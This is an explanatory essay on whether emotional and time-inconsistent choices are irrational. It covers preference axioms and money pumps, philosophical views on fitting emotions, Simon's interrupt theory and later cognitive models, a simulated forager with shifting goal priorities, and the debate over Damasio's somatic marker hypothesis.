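# Emotion, timing and inconsistent choice, and why formal decision systems find people hard to adapt to

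## What does it mean to call an emotional choice irrational?

Economists and computer scientists usually describe a decision-maker by one stable ranking of outcomes, and engineers use the same description when they build systems to predict people, work beside them or act on their behalf. But people rank outcomes differently when they are hungry or frightened, or when the outcome is an hour away instead of a year. People often attribute this mismatch to human irrationality. Calling a choice irrational can mean at least three things, however, and an emotional choice can be irrational in one sense but not in the others.

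### Feelings, rankings and numbers

*Affect* is the general word for feeling good or bad. It covers emotions such as anger or joy, bodily urges such as hunger, and moods, which often have no clear object. In *Emotion and Rationality*, a review of experiments from several disciplines, Pham sorts affect by its source. An *integral* emotion comes from the thing one is deciding about. If a patient deciding about an operation is afraid of it, the fear is integral, whether the dangers are real or imagined. An *incidental* emotion comes from something else, such as the same patient's anger about a parking fine, or a chronic anxiety that the patient would have brought to any decision. The fear may be a fair sign of how much is at stake in the operation, but the parking fine has no bearing on it.

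A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. The usual notation is A ≻ B for "prefers A to B", A ∼ B for "is indifferent between A and B", and A ≽ B for "likes A at least as much as B". *Utility* is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, so u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. The number records the ranking and need not measure pleasure or anything else inside a person.

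Such numbers exist only if the ranking meets certain conditions, which decision theorists have specified. One is *completeness*, which means that the person can compare any two options: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. This is a demanding condition. Collins, in *Rationality*, gives the example of someone who is unable to choose between two potential spouses. This person isn't indifferent, since someone indifferent could happily flip a coin. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them. Someone who has to pick one of five objects, and knows which she likes best, can leave the other four unranked.

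*Transitivity* means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a utility function exists when the list of options is finite, but one may not exist when there are infinitely many options. Suppose a parent ranks options by a child's safety and uses money only to break ties, so that no sum makes up for even the smallest loss of safety. The economist Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent this kind of ranking, a result mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*. Theorists rule out such rankings by also requiring continuity.

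*Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or property α, says that if a person would pick x from a menu S, she should also pick it from any shorter version of that menu, T, that still includes x. In symbols, where C(S) is the set of options she is willing to choose from S, if x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ T ⊆ S, then x ∈ C(T). Its companion, property β, says that if she is equally willing to take x or y from a menu, then when options are added, either both should remain acceptable or neither should. Under property α, a diner who takes the fish when the choice is fish or steak should not switch to steak on hearing that there is also chicken. But if the extra dish is something only a serious chef would attempt, the diner has learned that the kitchen is good and may sensibly risk the steak. One reply is that the properties apply only when changing the menu gives no information about the options, though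 according to the encyclopedia's notes, it is questionable whether anyone can identify those cases without already relying on something like α.

*Consistency over time* is the condition that matters most for what follows. A ≻ₜ B means that a person prefers A to B at time t, where A and B are outcomes with fixed dates. Someone who prefers A to B on Monday should still prefer it on Thursday, unless they have learned something relevant in between. People systematically break this condition as an event approaches by giving extra weight to whatever is available now.

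### Paying to stand still

The standard argument that preferences should be transitive, which Collins traces to Davidson and colleagues in 1955, is the *money pump*. In it, a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the option she prefers. She starts with A and 20 dollars, and a dealer makes her a series of offers.

| Offer | Why she accepts | She now holds | Money left |
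| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | A | $20 |
| C for A plus $1 | C ≻ A | C | $19 |
| B for C plus $1 | B ≻ C | B | $18 |
| A for B plus $1 | A ≻ B | A | $17 |

She has paid three dollars to end up with what she had at the start, and she wanted to take every step. The dealer can begin again, and after six rounds she has A and two dollars.

*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* answers the objection that she would see the whole series of swaps coming and refuse the first, by presenting a pump that works on someone who looks ahead. The idea can be reconstructed with an example. Suppose she holds A and knows that three offers are coming, each of which ends the dealing if she accepts it. The dealer will first offer to go away for a dollar, leaving her with A. If she refuses, he will offer B for A at no charge. If she refuses that, he will offer C for A, also at no charge.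 She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers C to A. At the middle offer she would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and she would take B because she prefers B to C. So at the first offer she is choosing between B and A minus a dollar. She likes A more than a dollar better than B, so she pays, even though she knows that refusing all three offers would leave her with A and all her money.

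Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all the axioms of expected utility theory in this way, including completeness and continuity. Such an argument shows that in some possible situation an otherwise rational person with the offending preferences would pay for something she could have kept for free. It tests the structure of her preferences and is little guide to how much money real people lose, since few of them are ever offered such a series of trades. *Rational choice* uses a similar idea to define choices as rational if they never lead, through a sequence of decisions, to an outcome that the person would not have chosen directly from all the outcomes on offer. By this definition the pumped trader is irrational, because she would never have picked "A and 17 dollars" over "A and 20 dollars". But the definition does not imply α or β, so even theorists who take exploitation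 seriously disagree about how many of the consistency conditions are requirements of reason.

### When a change of choice is not an error

The trader's preferences are circular at a single moment, whereas in most emotional inconsistency the person's ranking may be perfectly orderly at any one moment and then change.

Some changes in choice are clearly not mistakes. A thirsty runner comes home and chooses a glass of water over a sandwich. An hour later, no longer thirsty, she chooses the sandwich over the water. Her preference has reversed if the options are described only as "water" and "sandwich", but not if the outcomes include whether she is thirsty. If water has a utility of 10 when she is thirsty and 2 when she is not, and a sandwich has a utility of 6 either way, the same utilities account for both choices.

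But this repair can excuse any choice if the descriptions are fine enough, even those in the money pump. One could say that the trader wanted "C when already holding A", which is different from C. *What We Choose, What We Prefer* argues that an account of what people choose between should keep the consistency conditions plausible but still possible to violate, since conditions that nobody could break would be useless for many purposes.

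Whether an emotional choice is irrational depends largely on whether the feeling is part of the outcome or only present at the moment of choosing. Suppose a man in high spirits pays a dollar on Tuesday to swap a quiet Saturday for a party, then on Wednesday, tired and low, pays a dollar to swap back. He is two dollars poorer and has the Saturday he began with. His moods were not part of Saturday, so including them in the outcome cannot justify his choices, unless they were evidence of how he would feel at the weekend. A runner's thirst, by contrast, is part of what makes water worth having. A record of choices alone may look the same in both cases.

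That is a problem for the usual way of finding out what people want. *Revealed preference* is the assumption that a person's choices show her preferences, so if she takes A when B was available, she likes A at least as much. Economists like it because they can observe choices but not wants. *Rational choice* starts from a similar idea, and defines preferring A to B as being disposed to take A when B is the only alternative. Taken strictly, revealed preference implies that no one can choose against her own preferences. It implies that a vegetarian who orders a soup without knowing that it contains beef stock prefers beef stock, and that a smoker who has tried for ten years to stop prefers smoking.

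An *optimising system* picks the action with the highest expected utility under one fixed and consistent ranking. This is a precise version of what people tend to mean by a "purely logical" system. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose arriving on time has utility 10 and arriving late has utility 2. A train that is on time nine times in ten scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and a bus that is on time six times in ten scores 6.8, so the system books the train. Expected utility also needs a condition on gambles called *independence*, which is easy to confuse with the condition on menus. It requires that if A ≻ B, then a 30 per cent chance of A and otherwise C is better than a 30 per cent chance of B and otherwise C, and that the same holds for any other probability above zero.

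Anyone who uses such a system on a person's behalf assumes that the person has a ranking, that it meets the conditions, and that it stays the same from day to day. If the system learns the ranking by watching the person, its designers also assume some version of revealed preference. They need not assume anything about where the ranking came from or whether it is wise.

### Three different complaints

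People who call someone's emotional choice irrational may mean that it conflicts with that person's other choices, that the feeling behind it does not fit the facts, or that it defeats that person's own aims.

The consistency conditions concern conflict among choices. Pham calls this standard *logical* rationality, which covers sound inference as well as transitive preference. Emotional choices are not always less consistent. Pham cites a 1988 study by Fiedler in which good moods led to more intransitive preferences and sad moods to fewer. A single study from the 1980s is enough to support that point, but it is thin support for any general rule about sadness.

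Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a feeling can fail to fit the facts. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that, strictly speaking, it could not. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he describes reason as discovering how ideas are related and what causes what. Learning that one thing causes another doesn't move someone who is indifferent to both. The motive to act must therefore come from a passion, and only another motive can oppose it. Since reason can't supply one, it can never oppose a passion, and Hume calls it "the slave of the passions". He also argues that only something that represents the world can be false, and that a passion represents nothing. In his view, being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

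Hume argues that a passion can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, the mistake is in the judgment rather than the passion. If I want a piece of fruit because I think it is delicious, I will stop wanting it once you convince me that it is not. Without such a mistake, Hume thinks it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good to the greater.

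The comparison with thirst is the weak point, because fear, unlike thirst or height, is fear *of* something and seems open to correction in a way that thirst is not. In an interview with Price (2018), in *The Rationality of Emotion*, Ronald de Sousa explains the alternative he has defended since the 1970s. Each type of emotion has a *formal object*, a property that its target must have for the emotion to succeed in its own terms. The formal object of fear is the dangerous, so fear of a harmless thing fails, however natural it may be. De Sousa distinguishes this *success* from *satisfaction*. If I desire something that is not good and I get it, the desire is satisfied but unsuccessful, because the formal object of desire is the good. He admits that few have adopted his proposal to call successful emotions "true". The underlying idea, that emotions can be appropriate or inappropriate to their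 objects, is more widely accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion lists it as a point of broad agreement, and only a small minority of theorists now side with Hume in denying that emotions represent anything.

The same entry distinguishes fit from warrant and coherence. Fear of a shark beside you fits, because the shark is dangerous. Fear of a realistic replica steered by harmless marine biologists does not fit, but it is *warranted*, because you have good evidence of danger. Someone who fears flying and believes it is dangerous is at least *coherent*, but many people sincerely believe that flying is safe and are afraid anyway. Fit may also depend on who feels the emotion. Pål-Wallin argues in *Affective Engagement* that one cannot settle whether an emotion is fitting without looking at everything the person cares about. If that is right, an observer who knows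 all the facts about the situation but nothing about the person cannot tell whether her anger is fitting.

Another complaint is that an emotional choice works against the person's aims. Pham calls this standard *material* rationality, and gives compulsive gambling and excessive smoking as failures of it. The encyclopedia describes a man in a burning house who panics, ignores the fireman's directions and runs for the nearest door, which leads to the one part of the house with no exit, and he dies. His fear fitted the facts and safety was the right aim, but he chose the wrong means. An emotion can also serve someone's aims without fitting the facts. A customer who has lost his receipt shouts at a blameless shop assistant, who is intimidated and gives him a refund. Nobody has wronged him, so his anger does not fit, but it gets him what he came for. And a person who is terrified of aeroplanes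 and always takes the train may be entirely consistent in their choices, even if the terror is unreasonable.

Pham's definition of material rationality conflates a person's objectives with their self-interest. He describes a bystander who takes on an armed mugger to save the victim. Judged by self-interest this is foolish, so Pham introduces a third standard, *ecological* rationality, to make room for acts that serve society, morality or evolutionary purposes. But if the bystander wants to save the victim, the act serves his own objective, and defending it doesn't require a new kind of rationality. Hume's case of the person who knowingly takes the lesser good is harder. Pham would count choosing the inferior option as irrational, while Hume would say that the person simply wanted it more. They disagree about whether someone's aims are anything more than their strongest desire of the moment,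 which no consistency condition can settle.

### The Straw Vulcan

All of this is some distance from the popular picture of the rational person as someone without feelings. Galef, in *Communicating rationality to the public* (2011), a talk to a convention of sceptics, attacks that picture under the name of the "Straw Vulcan", a term that she borrowed from the website TV Tropes. The Vulcans are the aliens in *Star Trek* who suppress their emotions in order to live by logic, and the best known of them is the half-Vulcan officer Mr Spock. Galef's complaint is that Spock's logic is a caricature. She means by rationality two things: forming accurate beliefs, and acting in the way most likely to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Neither requires a person to be unemotional. Feelings can certainly spoil reasoning, she grants, but without them people would not care about one outcome more than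 another and would have no goals to reason towards. The economist's model of a rational actor takes those desires as given. (Galef later narrowed the point, in a comment that *Followup to*, a written summary of the talk, reports: emotions are necessary for forming goals *among humans*. An optimising system can have a goal because somebody typed one in.)

Hume explained the same confusion by observing that some passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On his account, when a level-headed person's reason seems to control emotion, a calm passion is prevailing over a violent one.

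Galef also rejects the idea that being rational means expecting everyone else to be rational. In the episode she uses, Spock's shuttle has crashed on a planet with hostile inhabitants. He arranges a display of superior weapons, expecting the aliens to see that they are outmatched and stay away. Instead, they are enraged and attack. Spock calls this "most illogical" and says that he is not responsible for their unpredictability. But he had seen plenty of evidence that other beings act on anger, and he left it out of his forecast. By Galef's definitions he was irrational on both counts, because he held a false belief and it wrecked his plan. She finds the same error in the argument of an economist who recommends harsher penalties for crime because people respond to incentives, although crime rates turn out to respond to penalties much less than he supposes. The writer Dan Gardner criticised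 the economist for not updating his model to fit the evidence. Galef accepts that criticism and objects only to Gardner's conclusion that one should not be "too rational" about crime policy.

She concedes that this is partly a point about words. It answers one objection to the idea of an optimising system, because nothing in the definition stops such a system from predicting how frightened or insulted people will behave. Whether any actual system has a good enough model to do so is an empirical question. *Emotion and decision making* (2015), a review of 35 years of research, gives some encouragement by describing emotions as predictable drivers of decisions, harmful in some cases and beneficial in others. Hume was less hopeful. He wrote that neither the calm passions nor the violent ones always prevail, and that the outcome depends on a person's character and "present disposition", so it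 is very hard to say what people will do when their motives conflict.

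## What do emotions do for a mind with many goals and little time?

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped write some of the first artificial intelligence programs, looked for the mechanism that decides which of several motives gets a person's attention. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) asks how a mind with many needs can survive in an unpredictable world when it can do only a few things at once. He concludes that it must be able to drop what it is doing when something urgent comes up. He considers much of what people call emotion to be this interruption and its effects.

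Simon was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had argued in 1963 that people think with feeling and serve many motives at once, while computer programs did neither. Simon agreed about the programs but thought the theory of thinking behind them could account for feelings and many motives with little change.

### One goal at a time

Simon's first premise is that the brain works *serially*, doing only a few things at a time. He suggests that in a tenth of a second, mental processes can affect only about seven familiar items in memory, such as digits or short words. His main evidence is how little people can attend to at once. He also argues that a system whose parts all ran at the same time would have trouble behaving coherently. If two parts depend on each other's results, something has to coordinate them, and that coordinator will itself work serially.

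Later theorists often describe the mind as doing more in parallel than this. But the argument also works from a weaker premise, that some resource cannot serve every goal at once. Attention is one such resource, and the body is another, since nobody can be in the kitchen and at the office at the same time.

The second premise is that goals form a hierarchy. To reach the 1400 block of a street, a person walks the length of a block, crosses the intersection, and repeats until they arrive. Walking a block means alternating left and right steps until the block ends. Every step serves the top goal, so a system like this is very single-minded.

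A mind with many goals also needs ways to stop working on one goal and return to the next one up. Simon gives four. Work can stop because of *achievement*, as when a chess player looking for checkmate finds it. It can stop because the result is good enough, which Simon calls *satisficing*, as when the player settles for any move that wins at least a pawn. It can stop because of *impatience*, when a set time has run out and the player makes the best move found so far. It can also stop because of *discouragement*, when the player has tried every method on her list and none has worked.

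The definition of an optimising system sets no limit on how long it may search for the best action. Three of Simon's four rules can leave a better option undiscovered. So a chess player may choose different moves in the same position on two evenings, even though she wants the same thing. She takes the first move she finds that wins a pawn, and on one evening she happens to look at the knight first.

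Such a mind can still serve many goals without emotion. It can queue a new goal until it finishes the current one, and it can give recurring needs, such as sleep, a fixed place in the day. It can also attach many conditions to a single goal. In Simon's example, a gentleman satisfies his hunger by dressing for dinner and eating legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork.

### Why a queue is not enough

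According to Simon, a queue works if the goals together take up only a small part of the available time and each one joins the queue well before it becomes a matter of survival. It fails when a need cannot wait for the current task to end. A mind with deadlines therefore needs an interrupt system. Simon says this system requires a process that watches more or less continuously, alongside other activity, for conditions that call for a change. The process must also be able to set the current task aside, whether the mind later resumes or abandons it.

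For hunger and thirst, he suggests a simple version. Each drive grows stronger with the hours since the person last ate or drank, generally faster for the need with the smaller reserve. When a drive reaches its threshold, it interrupts what the person is doing.

In an example with illustrative numbers, thirst rises by 2 units an hour and hunger by 1, and each interrupts the current task when it reaches 10. The task takes 12 hours of work. Eating and drinking take no time, and each resets its drive to zero.

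| Hour | Plain queue | With interrupts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Thirst 10, hunger 5; work continues | Thirst 10, hunger 5; stop to drink |
| 10 | Thirst 20, hunger 10; work continues | Thirst 10 again, hunger 10; stop for both |
| 12 | Thirst 24, hunger 12; task ends, both needs get their turn | Thirst 4, hunger 2; task ends |

Thirst first interrupts at hour 5 and hunger at hour 10. In the plain queue, both wait until hour 12. If a thirst of 20 is fatal, the worker with the plain queue dies two hours before finishing.

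The threshold at which a need interrupts other work matters as much as the interruption. Simon points out that a hunger mechanism has to suit both how much food the body can store and how long food usually takes to find. If the nearest water is six hours away, thirst will rise by 12 on the journey, so a worker who sets out when thirst reaches 10 will arrive too late. The threshold would have to be below 8.

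Simon distinguishes three classes of urgent need. Some come from events in the environment, such as a loud noise that signals danger. These events interrupt most reliably when they are both intense and unexpected. Other needs are bodily, and are usually a sign that one of the body's reserves is running out. The rest come from associations in memory, as when a thought makes someone anxious although nothing around them has changed.

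Simon also proposes that a sudden, intense stimulus first interrupts the goals in control and replaces them with others. This arouses the autonomic nervous system, which governs functions such as heart rate and sweating, and the person then senses the arousal as a feeling. On this account, the pounding heart follows the change of goals and does not cause it. Simon relies on experiments in which animals still showed normal emotional behaviour after substantial damage to the connections between the brain and the autonomic system.

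Simon thinks interruptions are mostly useful and can set off elaborate behaviour, such as a trained soldier's response to the sound of approaching aircraft. They do harm when the stimulus persists and keeps interrupting the response it provoked. Practice reduces the need for them. A novice cyclist breaks off a conversation whenever he has to attend to the road, while an experienced one can talk and balance at the same time. Simon likewise expects emotion to fade as a situation becomes familiar, and to be strongest where events are sudden and strange.

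Other people are the most active and unpredictable part of most people's surroundings, which would explain why dealing with them is so emotional. Simon admits that his theory does not firmly predict whether this emotion rises or falls with experience, because people learn to notice more social cues that call for interruption but also learn to anticipate what others will do. He also admits that the theory probably does not cover the intense emotion someone may feel while listening to music.

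A person can be interrupted without any change in what they ultimately prefer. The worker in the example may always prefer finishing her task to leaving it unfinished, and always care more about staying alive than about the task. With unlimited time to think, she could have planned her drinks in advance. Relying on a threshold instead takes less thought, but like any rule of thumb, it will sometimes interrupt her at the wrong moment.

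### Signals, modes and filters

Interruption explains why a fright starts better than why it lasts. Someone watching television alone in the house hears a door open. She stops following the programme at once, and she may stay wary long afterwards, even if nobody is there. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, argue that emotions both set a new priority and maintain it. They describe the mind as a collection of semi-independent processors that send two kinds of message. One kind has content, such as the information that a door has opened. The other, an *emotion signal*, has none. It spreads through the whole system, much as a hormone does, turns some processors on and others off, and leaves the system in a *mode* that favours a few goals and a few ready-made responses. The change can therefore happen before the person has reasoned about what to do.

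Oatley and Johnson-Laird think that these signals occur when a person's estimate of how likely a plan is to succeed changes, consciously or not. They propose five basic modes, largely because people in different cultures recognise the matching facial expressions, and they expect the number to change with further evidence.

| Emotion | What has happened to the plan | What the mode favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
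| Happiness | The steps towards a goal are succeeding | Carrying on, with adjustments |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed, or an active goal is lost | Doing nothing, or looking for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stopping, watching closely, perhaps escaping |
| Anger | Something frustrates a plan in progress | Trying harder, or attacking |
| Disgust | Something violates a goal concerning taste | Rejecting it, or withdrawing |

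A mode leaves some room for choice, unlike a reflex. A frightened animal may freeze or flee, and a person who has just been insulted may debate whether to retaliate. Oatley and Johnson-Laird use two programmers to illustrate the difference between a small setback and a change of mode. An experienced programmer finds an error, sees how to patch it, and stays content. A novice does not know what to type, and begins to wonder whether she is stupid, whether a wrong key will make things worse, and whether learning the system is worth the trouble. She could have told another person that she was lost, but the computer is in one of its normal states, waiting for input it can recognise, and she has no way to tell it that anything is wrong.

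The theory leaves the practical problem of which need to deal with first. The thirsty worker's hunger and thirst both reach their thresholds at hour 10, so thresholds alone don't settle it. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) breaks the decision into several assessments, including importance, urgency, cost and opportunity. A goal's *importance* depends on what the agent cares about for its own sake and on whether there are other ways to get it. Its *urgency* depends on how soon it becomes impossible or loses value. At a quarter to five, a person who wants the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes left, while a student who loses five marks for each day an essay is late has a goal that loses value gradually. If a level of 20 is fatal for both hunger and thirst, the worker has five hours left to drink and ten to eat, so thirst is more urgent.

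But assessing goals also takes time and attention, so Beaudoin and Sloman add a filter that comes before any careful assessment. Each motive has a degree of *insistence*, a quick, rough estimate of its importance and urgency, and reaches attention only if its insistence exceeds a threshold. The threshold can rise while the agent is doing something important. Because the estimate is rough, the filter will sometimes let in a trivial worry or keep out an emergency.

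They wanted to test these ideas on a simulated nursery. A robot nursemaid supervises robot babies that can fall into ditches, run out of battery, fall ill, or hit one another when an area is crowded. Simple robot nannies report problems and carry out orders, and the infirmary can reasonably treat three babies at a time. The nursemaid receives more alarms than it can answer, so it cannot work through them in order. Beaudoin was still writing the program in 1991, and the paper gives a specification but no results.

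Beaudoin and Sloman also deny that people can put all their goals on one scale. They see no common unit for comparing a goal that is good for a person's health with one that is good for her friendships, so they reject the condition of completeness. They add that a common scale would make people's ordering of their goals transitive, "which is contrary to the facts". But they report no measurements of intransitive choice, and failing to compare two goals is different from ranking three in a circle.

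### A separate mechanism or a by-product?

Oatley and Johnson-Laird argue that emotion has its own signalling system, which evolved to manage changes of plan. Beaudoin and Sloman object that people change their plans all day and are seldom emotional when they do. Limiting the theory to changes that affect important goals would not fully answer this objection, because people can also replan without emotion when a great deal is at stake, as a surgeon may on finding an unexpected bleed.

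Sloman had held a different view since at least 1981, when he and Croucher traced emotions to interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions in *Why robots will have emotions*. The fulfilment or violation of one motive, real or imagined, can disturb processes that serve another. On this view, no component has the job of producing emotions, just as no stretch of road has the job of producing traffic jams. Beaudoin and Sloman describe an emotional state as one in which certain thoughts tend to get through the filter and take up attention. A man in love may keep thinking about the same person while he is trying to work, even if he has considered the matter carefully and decided against it, because the filter selects thoughts by their insistence, regardless of what he has decided. So a feeling can occupy someone's mind without changing what they think best.

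*The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck, 2002), an IBM research report, argues for a dedicated emotion mechanism. It quotes a 1999 passage in which Sloman writes that mechanisms required for intelligence sometimes produce emotions, but that this does not mean intelligence requires emotions. The report's main objection is that if every conflict between processes needs its own solution, the designer must foresee all of them, whereas a general emotion mechanism could coordinate the system in situations nobody anticipated. It also cites experiments in which positive moods helped people solve problems and learn, which is hard to explain if emotions are only alarms or conflicts over resources.

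The evidence about moods counts against treating all affect as interruption. The design argument is weaker. It shows that a complex mind needs some general means of coordination, but Sloman had already proposed several, including the filter. Alvarado and colleagues use "emotion" for whatever does the coordinating, and say that many theorists think it is always present, noticed or not. That broad usage makes emotion necessary almost by definition, whereas Sloman uses the word for particular disturbances. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the word means. The remaining question is whether a person can lose the feelings and still be able to set priorities.

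### A simulated forager with changing priorities

In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a computer model that gives some idea of how much changing priorities helps an agent. The agent is on a three-by-three grid with one fruit tree and one box of batteries. It starts with 6 units of energy, and each action uses one. Fruit earns "achievement" reward, and a battery restores energy to full and earns "energy" reward. The game ends when the energy runs out or the agent asks for help.

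They trained the model in two stages. First they used *reinforcement learning*, a method that adjusts a program's behaviour to increase a numerical reward, to train a controller that can act under any weighting of the two rewards. At each step it picks the action with the highest value of

w₁ × (expected future achievement reward) + w₂ × (expected future energy reward),

where w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going for fruit promises 8 units of achievement and −4 of energy, and going for a battery promises 2 and 6. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, fruit scores 6.8 and the battery 2.4. With the weights reversed, fruit scores −2.8 and the battery 5.6. (In the real controller the expected rewards also depend on the weights.) Liu and colleagues then froze this controller and trained a second network to set the weights afresh at every step from the current state of the game.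 Its only reward was for surviving. They call its output an "emotional preference", meaning a change in the priority of goals that depends on the agent's situation, and make no claim that the agent feels anything.

They compared it with eleven fixed weightings, two hand-written rules and an agent trained directly to survive. These are the averages over 200,000 games:

| Method | Steps survived | Fruit collected |
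| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |
| Learned, changing weights | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| Rule: all weight on energy while any battery remains | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Best fixed weights (half and half) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Rule: weight mostly on energy when 3 units or fewer remain | 11.81 | 1.47 |

The learned weights changed in sensible ways. In 93.3 per cent of the states where the network put nearly all the weight on achievement, there was no battery left to collect. But a single common-sense rule about batteries could provide most of the same advantage over fixed weights. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to fixed weights, because the controller's own rewards gave it a reason to end the game early by asking for help, and with fixed weights it did so in practically every game.

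The rule in the bottom row is the closest to Simon's threshold for thirst, and it did worse than not changing priorities at all. It may have reacted too late. On a three-by-three grid the batteries can be four moves away, and an agent with 3 units of energy can't reach them. Simon warned about this problem with search time, and it shows that how well an interrupt works depends on where its threshold is set.

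The agent trained directly to survive lived longest, with a single unchanging goal and no separate process for setting priorities. It also lasted longer in a harder version of the game with dangerous areas and a third reward for safety, surviving 16.26 steps compared with 14.81 for the agent with changing weights. Liu and colleagues explain that their own agent can choose only among behaviours that the frozen controller has already learned. They prove that the loss from this restriction is at most the product of γ/(1 − γ), the largest mismatch between the ideal behaviour and what the controller can do, and the best achievable score, where γ is the weight that each step gives to the next. The value of γ/(1 − γ) is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99. If the controller can already produce the ideal behaviour, the loss is zero.

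Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers one function of emotion and leaves out bodily responses, social understanding and experience. The model has no memory, so its agent cannot stay wary after a danger has passed, which is the feature Oatley and Johnson-Laird added to Simon's theory. They tested the model only in small artificial worlds, where the agent's priorities shifted but always served the single overall goal of survival. Beaudoin and Sloman doubt that people have a single overall goal.

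### Elliot and the four decks

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made a stronger claim, that people cannot decide well without emotion. His best-known evidence is a patient he calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed a tumour from the front of Elliot's brain, along with damaged tissue around it. Afterwards he still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could not keep to a schedule at work and might spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a set of documents. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage, and he described all this with no sign of distress. Damasio suspected that the lack of feeling explained the bad decisions.

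Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means "of the body"). *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, describes it as a scientific version of "gut feeling". According to the hypothesis, when something goes badly, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, links the situation to the bodily state that accompanied it. A similar situation later brings back the emotional response. For instance, a proposal resembling one that ended in fraud makes a person uneasy before she has read the terms. The brain may also represent the bodily state without the body changing, a shortcut Damasio calls the "as-if body loop". Damasio makes a bodily state, or the brain's imitation of one, part of how people decide, whereas in Simon's sequence bodily arousal follows the change of priorities.

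He, Antoine Bechara and other colleagues devised the Iowa gambling task to measure the failure they saw in such patients. As *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes it, a player receives $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. Cards from decks A and B pay about $100 each, and cards from C and D about $50, but some cards carry penalties. Ten cards from A or B bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250, while ten from C or D bring in $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. Someone who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the game, more than the original stake.

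Healthy players tended to move towards decks C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage went on drawing from A and B. In 1997 Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, and to avoid the bad decks, before they could explain why. The patients never developed the sweating response, and they kept choosing badly even when they knew which strategy was right.

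Maia and McClelland challenged the claim about healthy players in 2004. They thought the open questions Bechara and colleagues had asked about what players knew and felt were too vague to bring out everything a player had learned. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, they had players rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average wins, losses and net result. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices. If they knew which decks were good, the experiment gives no reason to think an unconscious bodily signal was guiding them.

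*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* summarises objections from a broader 2006 critique by Dunn and colleagues and from other critics. It is unclear whether the emotional responses come before the choices or follow from them. Healthy players also vary considerably, which makes impairment harder to define. The results fit other explanations too. Decks A and B, for example, pay more on every card, so they look better until the penalties mount up. A patient who has trouble giving up a first impression would therefore fail the task even with his emotions intact.

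Defenders answer that these criticisms don't refute the hypothesis and that other kinds of evidence support it. They add that critics wrongly assume that somatic markers are unconscious or replace reasoning. This is a reasonable reply to Maia and McClelland, since a player could feel uneasy about a deck and also know why. But accepting it means giving up the most striking claim, that the body reacts to a bad deck before the player consciously knows it is bad.

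The body's role is also in doubt. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, argues that there is overwhelming evidence against the idea that bodily responses are an important source of emotion, and that Damasio's theory is a weakened revival of a nineteenth-century one. The as-if loop protects the hypothesis from some of this evidence, because a decision with no measurable bodily response can be attributed to the loop. But it also makes the bodily part of the theory much harder to test.

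Even if these objections are right, the patients' difficulties are real. Damage to one region of the brain can leave intelligence and memory largely intact and still ruin a person's decisions. But the loss of feeling may not be the cause. The injury might destroy something that both feeling and good judgment depend on, just as a blown fuse can turn off both the lights and the fridge, although the fridge does not need the lights to run. Sloman could therefore accept all these cases and still deny that intelligence requires emotion.

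Elliot's case counts against the idea that a person who lost his feelings would reason better, like Mr Spock. A patient who knows that A and B are the losing decks but keeps drawing from them is as much of a problem for revealed preference as the smoker who has tried for ten years to stop.

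## How do passing feelings and bodily states change what people choose?

Elliot's difficulty was that he felt too little, but most people feel plenty, and at any given moment much of it comes from something other than the decision they are making. Psychologists have proposed several ways that passing states can change a choice. A person may mistake her mood for a fact about the options. An emotion may change how dangerous the world looks to her or what she is trying to do, and a strong urge may keep her from thinking about anything else. She may also misjudge what she will want later, because she expects to feel then much as she feels now.

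### Mistaking a mood for evidence

In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it. This is often sensible, since a house that makes a buyer uneasy may well have something wrong with it. But people can't always tell where a feeling came from. According to *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016), they tend to treat whatever they are feeling as a reaction to whatever they are thinking about. So someone who is asked about her life when the rain has made her feel low may conclude that it is going badly.

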